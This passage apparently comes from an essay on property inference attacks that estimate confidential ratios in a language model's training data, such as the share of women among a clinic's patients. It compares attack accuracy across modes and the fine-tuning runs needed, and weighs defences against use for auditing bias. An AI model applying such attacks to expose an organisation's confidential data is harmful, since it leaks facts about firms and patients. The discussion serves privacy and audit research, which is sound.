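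The stronger case for secrecy concerns the organisation. Huang and colleagues distinguish the privacy of individuals from the confidentiality of a dataset, giving the example of a hospital that treats many people with HIV and does not disclose this, to avoid stigma. A firm's customer-service chatbot might reveal that most of its customers have low incomes. Chase and colleagues imagine a company that shares a spam filter trained on its internal email. If the filter revealed that the emails became more negative shortly before the quarterly results, that would interest investors. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two retailers train a joint recommendation system, and one learns which kind of product sells best for the other.

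In these cases the ratio is a fact about a named party that competitors cannot look up. How much an attack reveals depends on what they could already have guessed. A rival who assumes that about half of a clinic's patients are women learns a good deal from an estimate that is off by one to four points, as in chat-completion mode. An estimate that is off by nine points, as with the Llama models in question-answering mode, is much less useful, and it requires 35 fine-tuning runs. A clinic that only needs a chatbot to answer questions can therefore protect the share of women among its patients fairly easily by training only on the doctors' replies. This does not protect the diagnoses, which the replies also mention.

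Keeping ratios secret can also harm patients. Domingo-Ferrer thinks these attacks are more useful for checking whether a model's training data were biased or incomplete than for spying, and Huang and colleagues concede that their 2026 defence could hide such problems. A regulator could run the sampling attack on a medical chatbot to check whether it had learned from too few women. But after preference training, the chatbot would generate about as many female patients as male ones, even if only 30 per cent of the patients in its training data had been women.
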